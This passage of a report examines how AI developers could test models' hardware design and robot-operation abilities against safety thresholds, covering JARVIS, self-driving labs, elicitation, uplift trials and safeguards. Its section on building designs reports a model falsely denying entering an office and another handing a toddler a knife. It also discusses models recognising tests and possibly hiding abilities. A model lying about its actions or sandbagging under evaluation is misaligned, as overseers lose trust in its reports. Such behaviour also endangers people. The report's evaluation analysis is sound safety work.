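A robot's body also cannot perform without a controller. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* expresses this dependence as one search inside another. Let ω be a body, π a controller and *R*(π, ω) the pair's performance. The inner search finds the best controller for each body, π\*(ω) = argmax *R*(π, ω) over all π. The outer search then picks the body that performs best with its best controller, ω\* = argmax *R*(π\*(ω), ω) over all ω.

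An invented example shows why the order of work matters. The figures are metres of rough ground that each robot crosses.

| | Rolling program | Stepping program |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled body | 6 | 1 |
| Legged body | 2 | 9 |

An engineer who has only the rolling program will choose the wheeled body. She will then find no better program for that body and will stop at 6 metres. To find the legged robot, which crosses 9 metres, she has to search over pairs of body and program.

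That search takes a lot of computation, because even a small change to the body can make a trained controller useless, and each new body may need training from scratch. *LACE-CRAFT* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the wasted computation. Language models propose changes to both a simulated robot's body and the reward used to train it, and the new robot starts with its predecessor's controller. The system also continues training the unchanged robot and keeps whichever version performs best.

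On five simulated movement tasks, average scores were 6% to 92% higher than with an earlier method that trained every controller from scratch, though the new method also used slightly more training. A controller can carry over this way only if the new body has the same joints and sensors. Wen and colleagues also built a prototype that walked indoors.

Anyone testing the design of a moving machine has to decide what will control it. Using a standard controller isolates the effect of the design, but bodies that need an unusual controller will score lower than they should. If the AI model writes the controller, a poor score could come from either the body or the control program. In simulation, an evaluator could easily test each design with both controllers. The agents in Nehme and colleagues' experiment wrote their own control programs and revised them along with the robots, so the results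 measure design and control together.

Good design can replace control. The survey on co-design cites the passive dynamic walker, a machine whose body is built so that it walks stably without software. A model could design such a machine without being able to operate any machine.

### JARVIS, an agent that designs, builds and tests

*JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the University of Georgia that both designs and operates hardware. The system uses Claude Opus 5.5 for reasoning. In the reported run, in November, it designed a circuit board, made it on desktop machines and tested it.

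A person asked in plain words for a notch filter, a circuit that blocks one narrow band of frequencies, and the model set the numerical requirements itself. The filter had to cut the 60 Hz hum of the electricity supply by at least 40 decibels, to a hundredth of its amplitude or less. Far from 60 Hz, at 1 Hz and 10,000 Hz, it could change the signal by no more than 0.6 decibels.

The model chose a twin-T, a classic circuit that blocks the frequency *f* = 1/(2π*RC*), where *R* is a resistance and *C* a capacitance. With *R* = 26,400 ohms and *C* = 100 nanofarads, *f* is 60.29 Hz. To allow for imperfect components, the model simulated 300 boards with random errors in the part values, and all of them exceeded the 40-decibel target.

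Before using any material, the model rehearsed all 42 steps of the build in a digital twin, a simulation of the bench that runs the same programs as the real machines. It had made the twin by scanning the bench with a robot arm's 3D scanner and placing a 3D model of each machine at its scanned position. The rehearsal exposed five mistakes. For instance, the original test plan included no measurements between 56.2 and 68.1 Hz, so it would have missed the bottom of the notch and rejected a good board. In the first layout, the pattern that starts the printer's ink flowing would have crossed the circuit.

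The person then approved the plan in one typed sentence. The arm carried the board to a printer that draws circuits in silver ink, to a machine that places components, and to a test station. It also changed the printer's tools eight times. When the printer didn't recognise a tool, the model had the arm remove and reseat it. The run took 2 hours 39 minutes, more than half of it spent on heating and cooling, and nobody touched the bench.

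The finished board cut the 60 Hz signal by 50.6 decibels, to about 1/340 of its size. But it also cut the 1 Hz signal by 1.29 decibels, or about 14%, which is more than twice the limit. The board failed under the model's own rule that a board must meet every requirement to pass.

The model concluded that the circuit's output was too heavily loaded. It proposed dividing every resistance by ten and multiplying every capacitance by ten, which leaves *R* × *C*, and so the blocked frequency, unchanged. The twin predicts that the new board will pass. The system has drawn and simulated this board but hasn't built it, so the experiment has not yet shown that the redesign works.

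JARVIS shows why separate scores are useful. The model operated the machines successfully through all 42 steps, but a pass-or-fail test of the whole cycle would have recorded a failure. The fault lay elsewhere, though Zhou and colleagues could not say exactly where. The design may have allowed for too little load from the test instrument, or current may have leaked across the printed board, which would be a fabrication fault.

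One run can't show how often the system would succeed, and the bench setup made success much easier. Blank boards were ready, the machines had the parts they needed, and the model could consult its records of which procedures had worked before. Code limited the arm's speed, the heater's temperature and the test voltage, and kept the arm out of zones around each machine. A person stood at the emergency stop throughout. The 2 hours 39 minutes exclude the time spent on design and rehearsal.

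In Wang and colleagues' exam, Opus 5.5 solved only 25% of hard robot tasks using the robot's sensors. These tasks differ greatly from making a circuit board, but the contrast suggests that a rehearsed job on a familiar bench demands much less of an operator. The board's design was also modest, with eight electrical components in a well-known arrangement. Zhou and colleagues compare the layout to the work of "a capable newcomer rather than a seasoned designer".

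### Laboratories that make what they lack

In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments that software chooses. Zhou and colleagues point out that most of these laboratories vary a recipe within a fixed workflow. The software might try a hundred mixtures of the same chemicals, but people have already decided which machines will handle them and in what order. Work of this kind takes skill at operating equipment but almost none at designing it.

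Bai and colleagues' system, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, also develops the workflow. Researchers give it a goal and photographs of the laboratory, and it builds a digital twin and works out how to move samples between machines. In its main experiment, it made quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals). It sent 236 commands to a pipetting robot, then used a robot arm to move the plate of samples through 19 stages.

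A device for stirring samples had nothing to hold the vials in place, so the system also designed a holder with three openings and printed it in plastic. A robot arm picked up the holder and pressed it into the device, and the system then stirred a vial in it.

| | What changes from one job to the next | Who designs the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Most self-driving laboratories | The quantities in a recipe | People |
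| Bai and colleagues' laboratory | The workflow and, in one case, a part | Mostly people; AI designed the vial holder |
| JARVIS | The circuit board it makes | AI designs the boards and fixtures; people supply the machines |

Zhou and colleagues classify Bai and colleagues' system as not building devices. That is reasonable if a device has to do something by itself, since the holder the system made has no moving parts or circuits. Even so, the system had to recognise that a holder was missing, then design, make and use one.

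People still had to give approval and supply some of the facts. On one platform, an operator helped determine how far to lower a needle, which the cameras could not show. The system's AI agents sometimes repeated themselves in their exchanges until a person stepped in. Bai and colleagues warn that safety limits must not depend on the model refusing dangerous instructions, and they put a layer of checks between the model and the machines.

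The vial holder also shows that testing operation only with complete equipment can underestimate what a model can do. If the holder were missing, the model would fail to stir a vial in such a test, even though a model with access to a printer could make the holder. The more easily a model can make small parts, the less we can infer from a customer's laboratory equipment about what the model could do there.

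## Which evaluations each choice requires

AI developers already test some of their models on hardware, but they don't use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. A hardware threshold would require them to do so, and they would have to fit the tests into the weeks before a release.

### What developers test now

On 9 November 2026, the day it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic published *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026), which describes a test in which Claude designed a handheld virtual pet, a speakerphone and a hub for a voice assistant. None of the circuits needed correcting after the prototypes were built. According to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026), an outside company built all three, and the test covered component selection, board layouts and firmware (the software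 built into a device). A little over a year earlier, the models Anthropic tried could not reliably lay out a circuit board.

Three devices are a small sample, but the method suits a threshold well because success depended on whether the built device worked. Anthropic presented the result as an achievement, however, listing the devices and "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" alongside a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The threshold decisions for Mythos 5.2 that the blogger Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) concern biological weapons, misalignment and automated AI research.

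Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, makes the same division. The chapter on threshold evaluations covers chemical and biological weapons and the risks of autonomous models. BenchCAD, a test of hardware design, appears six chapters later under general capabilities, between tests of chart reading and computer use. The card has no section on robots.

The other two large developers do much the same.

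| Developer | Tests of hardware ability | How the company used them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | BenchCAD, three electronic devices, robotics evaluations | As evidence of general ability |
| OpenAI | A simulated laboratory workflow | As an exploratory test within biology |
| Google DeepMind | Robot reasoning and safety scores for its robotics model | As product information |

Outside evaluators have concentrated on AI research. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 using scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and ten business days of access to the model. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported observations of an early version from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release.

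Judging by how quickly Leet and colleagues set up their benchmark, an evaluator could test a model's ability to operate a robot arm within ten days. Ten days would rarely be enough to order custom circuit boards, assemble them and find the faults, so a developer would have to send designs from an early version of the model to a workshop, then check whether the final version was much better at design.

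Developers' own procedures may not reveal which tests are missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks outside their existing categories, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

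Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since rewritten their frameworks, but part of the criticism still applies. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross Anthropic's second biological threshold, but asks what higher score would have crossed it. A hardware threshold would be open to the same criticism unless, before running the tests, the developer wrote down what score would cross it.

### Four plans for one release

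Suppose a developer has seven weeks between the first testable version of a model and its release. The table shows what the developer might do in that time under each choice of threshold. All the figures are illustrative, and the times assume the developer already has the equipment and staff.

| | Design | Operation | Both | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 60 briefs for harmless devices, from a bracket to a walking robot | 30 harmless jobs on a robot arm, a wheeled robot and a simulated water plant | Both sets, plus five jobs that run from a brief to a working machine | Harmless stand-ins for the hardest steps in six scenarios |
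| Equipment | Design software, simulators and a workshop | The machines, good robot policies and spare parts | All of these in one place | Whatever the scenarios need, plus figures on machines in use |
| Graders | Software, then engineers who don't know which designs came from the model | People who watch the videos and check the sensor logs | The same people, plus someone who records every human intervention | Outside experts in each scenario, and a statistician |
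| Time | Four weeks, mostly waiting for parts | Three weeks, including repairs | Six weeks | Three months at first, then three weeks per release |
| Early warning | Most designs work after an engineer corrects them twice | The model does half the jobs when it can retry | Either of these, or a whole job with one human repair | Estimated added harm reaches half the limit |
| What it misses | Dangerous use of machines already on sale | New devices that people build and use | How many machines the model could reach | Any scenario that nobody wrote |

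Evaluators can use harmless tasks to test whether a model could produce dangerous drawings, so nobody has to produce them. The tasks must be as difficult as the dangerous ones. Someone who knows why a particular device is hard to make could choose a crop sprayer or sorting machine that needs equally tight tolerances and equally rare expertise.

The plan for possible harm takes more than seven weeks the first time. The developer could do the full study on an existing model, find the steps that held people back, and retest only those steps before each release. This would save a lot of time, but a new model might enable a route that was judged impossible in the old study.

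An alert threshold may also give less warning than its designers expect. *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that on BenchCAD, Fable 5.1 scored 0.444 with tools and Fable 5.2 scored 0.835. Anthropic released the two models ten weeks apart. With an alert level of 0.6 and a critical level of 0.8, Fable 5.1 would not have triggered an alert, and Fable 5.2 would have passed both levels. Testing several versions during training would help, because one of them might score between the two levels.

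For operation, graders should record more than the number of successes. A robot can finish a job after hitting a person or breaking a shelf, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar systems, warns that a completion rate mixes such cases with safe successes. A misuse threshold should count both as ability, since an attacker may not mind the damage, but the difference is crucial when assessing the risk of accidents.

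Thirty jobs are also too few to reveal much about rare mistakes. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time, which means 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. When a model makes no dangerous mistake in *n* independent runs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate of such mistakes is below about 3/*n*, which is 10% after 30 runs and 1% after 300. The operation plan can therefore show that a model can do a job long before anyone can show that it does the job safely.

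### Getting the best out of the model

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform as well as it can. Fable 5.2's score of 0.835 came from a set-up with added tools. It scored 0.754 in BenchCAD's standard set-up, which has the same kinds of task, such as rebuilding parts from drawings and wiring circuit boards. A developer with a critical level of 0.8 would have concluded that the model reached it only in the set-up with added tools.

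OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the cyberattack ability that put GPT-6 Astra over the Critical threshold as one the model has "with the right tools and access". A finding about hardware would need a similar condition, and the developer would have to specify the tools.

The evaluation could begin with a version of the model without safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only", so that refusals don't hide ability. The model would get a simulator, accurate distance measurements, a way to write and run programs, and the best robot policy a customer could obtain. It would have several tries at each task and keep its notes between them.

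Engineers would then spend a fixed time, perhaps five days, improving the set-up and record the score each evening. If the scores were 30%, 42%, 50%, 53% and 54%, further work would probably add little. If they were 30%, 38%, 46%, 54% and 62%, the score was still rising steadily when the engineers stopped, and the developer should expect customers to get better results than it did in its own tests.

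When a model operates a robot through a separate policy, much of the skill may belong to the policy. Testing each alone and then both together would separate their contributions. Suppose the policy completes 40% of jobs by itself, the model completes 10% by commanding the robot directly, and the two together complete 65%. A customer can achieve 65%, so that is the figure to compare with an operation threshold. A developer measuring possible harm also needs to know that the model added 25 points, because people could complete 40% of jobs with the policy alone.

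With better elicitation, a set of hard tasks becomes too easy sooner. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability from the results. To do so, it would have needed more hard tasks ready to use. A set of 30 robot jobs could also become too easy. The developer should have the next set ready before that happens, because replacements take longer to prepare when someone has to build them.

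### Building some of the designs

About a third of the robots that passed in Nehme and colleagues' simulator failed on the real course, so an evaluation of design ability that relies on simulation should also include building some of the designs. The developer can build a random sample of the designs that passed in simulation and a smaller sample of those that failed, since a simulator may also reject designs that would work.

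Suppose 36 of the 60 designs pass in simulation, a score of 60%. The workshop builds 12 of those 36, and 8 work. It also builds 6 of the 24 rejected designs, and 1 works. The estimated number of working designs is 36 × 8/12 + 24 × 1/6 = 28, or 47% of the 60. But with samples this small, the true share could be roughly 30% to 65%. If the threshold is 50%, the developer should build more designs or treat the model as having crossed it.

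Simulation is a weaker substitute when the developer wants to test safeguards. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written hypotheticals. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

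Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. The models often failed to understand their surroundings, which written tests had described for them. A developer that tests refusals only in writing therefore can't assume the model will also refuse when it has to recognise the danger through a camera. Even the simulated robot is in some ways easier to work with than a real one, for instance because nothing wears out.

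A model may also behave differently because it recognises a simulation. Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test in a way that affected a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

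Those audits concerned conduct rather than skill with machines. Still, a model that treats a simulated factory as a test might be unusually careful there, or might hide what it can do. Running a few jobs both in simulation and on real machines would show roughly how much the results differ. It would not isolate the cause, because real cameras and motors also affect the results.

### Measuring help to people

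To measure uplift, the developer has to randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare their results, because tests of the model alone can't measure it. Hardware makes these randomized trials expensive.

In the greenhouse robot example, 30% of novices could get the robot running by themselves and 50% could with a model's help. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 90 people in each group. If each of the 180 people used a robot for four hours, five robots would be busy for 18 eight-hour days. Detecting a large effect takes far fewer people. If the success rates were 20% and 70%, fewer than 20 per group would be enough.

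Developers can save money by asking people how much the model helped. In a biology trial of Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz quotes, each of two scenarios had 16 participants. Thirteen in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5.

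These answers are useful, but the participants and graders were giving opinions about something they did not see happen. People who have just finished a task with help may misjudge how they would have managed alone. The time saved was also a poor guide to quality, since no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Some teams had trouble with the product and its tools rather than with the model, so a smoother set-up might have produced better reports.

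If the hardware is harmless, graders can check whether a design is feasible by having someone build it. In a design trial, participants could submit their files and a workshop could build a sample of each group's designs, which is much cheaper than giving every participant a bench. A trial of operation needs machines for the participants to use and supervisors who can stop a novice from injuring someone.

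The choice of baseline also affects how many participants an evaluation needs. In the greenhouse example, comparing the new model with both no AI and the best model already on sale would require 270 people. Participants without AI might also do unusually badly if they rely on AI at work.

Few developers would run such a trial for every release. They could test the model alone each time and run the trial when the model came close to finishing jobs unaided. Before Project Fetch, Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.1 could do the tasks by itself and found that it got stuck connecting to the robot. That was a good time for a trial, because people could get past that step and the model could help with the rest. Once a model can do the whole job from a one-page brief, a trial adds little, since anyone who can write the brief can have the model do the work.

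A model can give dangerous help well before it comes close to designing hardware alone. A developer that waits for the model to score well on its own might miss that it can already explain one crucial step to an engineer who knows the others. Trials in which experts design hardware with the model's help should therefore start earlier than trials with novices. They can also be smaller if the developer chooses tasks that experts almost never finish without the model.

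### Safeguards to match

Stelling and colleagues describe good thresholds as coming in pairs. If a measure of risk reaches one level, a measure of control must reach another. A hardware evaluation must therefore test the safeguards as well as the model's abilities, and the safeguards needed depend on which ability crossed the threshold.

| Safeguard | Mainly for | Who provides it | How to test it |
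|---|---|---|---|
| Screening requests | Design | Model developer | Testers try to get the drawings for a forbidden device one part at a time |
| Protecting the weights | Both | Model developer | A hired team tries to steal a decoy file |
| Limiting access to machines | Operation | Model developer, cloud services | Testers try to connect 50 robots through several accounts |
| Physical interlocks | Operation | Robot maker | Engineers bypass the model and send unsafe commands straight to the robot |
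| Stopping a fleet | Operation | Robot maker, owner | The owner holds an unannounced drill |

Anthropic already has an access system that could suit hardware design. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, but Fable has safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos without some of those safeguards. A developer could do the same for hardware, so that a vetted aerospace company could get designs that the public version refuses.

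Screening would probably be harder for hardware than for biology, because a request that names a dangerous pathogen is easy to flag, while a motor mount could be part of almost any machine. Screening would have to follow a whole project, and it would sometimes block honest engineers. Anthropic accepts this drawback in cybersecurity, where it knows that its filters for Fable 5.1 block some harmless work. Screening would not stop someone who had stolen the model's weights, so a design threshold needs strong security as well as screening.

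A filter on the developer's servers is much less useful for operation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* explains that the same command can have different physical consequences depending on the state of the machine and its surroundings, so the command alone isn't enough to judge whether it is acceptable. For example, an instruction to move a robot arm forward 30 cm is fine if the cell is empty but dangerous if someone is leaning into it.

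The robot maker is better placed to prevent that. It can fit an interlock, a device that blocks movement unless a condition is met, such as a gate being closed. It also has to give each machine a safe way to stop, which for a balancing humanoid means more than cutting the power. The model developer can still limit how many machines one customer connects and keep records of what those machines did.

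An operation threshold would thus depend on companies outside the developer's framework. The developer could require robot makers by contract to install interlocks, and cut off those that didn't. If it has published the weights, it can't cut them off, and only regulators could require the interlocks.

A threshold based on possible harm leaves the choice of safeguard open. If an attacker needs one rare component, for example, checks by its suppliers may do more good than any change to the model. Those checks could be the cheapest way to prevent the harm, but the developer can't supervise the suppliers, so it should confirm that they actually refuse suspicious orders before relying on them.

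### What if the developer doesn't know the machine?

A model developer might object that it can't test how well its model operates hardware because it doesn't know what customers will connect the model to. Anthropic's 5.1 models output only text, but a customer can turn that text into commands for a crane or a drone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* partly supports this objection. It treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole deployed system and warns that evidence from one body or configuration may not hold after a significant change.

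Even a developer's own products can change after the tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and on 29 September added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that use the same model (OpenAI, 2026). If a developer can't describe all its own uses of a model on release day, it can't list other people's uses either.

But the objection is much stronger against certifying that a model is safe than against setting a threshold on its ability. Certifying safety would require evidence for every machine, while a developer can show that a model has crossed an operation threshold by finding one machine of the relevant class that it operates well enough. For example, a model that operates a common robot arm well enough requires safeguards, regardless of what other machines customers own.

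A poor result is harder to interpret, because the model might do better with a machine that the developer didn't try. Testing the model with the most widely used machines reduces this risk, as long as the developer keeps the list of machines current. Rachman and colleagues report that about 5 million single-purpose industrial robots are in use. Manufacturers shipped only about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, but forecasters expected around 82,000 shipments in 2026. A developer could reasonably have left humanoids out of its tests in 2024, but would have needed to add them since.

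Developers can also learn more about the machines their models operate than the objection implies. When a model runs on their servers, they can often see descriptions of the tools a customer has given it, and they could require customers to declare machines above a certain size or number. Some customers would lie, and a command relayed through another program might reveal nothing about the machine, but honest declarations would still show developers which machines to test next.

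Whoever combines the model with a machine should do the remaining testing. The developer could publish its results and list the machines, robot policies and control interfaces it tested, and the robot maker would then test its own product with the model inside. This division would make sense for a delivery robot from an established company. It wouldn't help with a hobbyist who connects a downloaded model to a second-hand industrial arm, so a developer that plans to publish its model's weights should test the model with the most dangerous machines people can readily buy, even if none of its current customers uses them.
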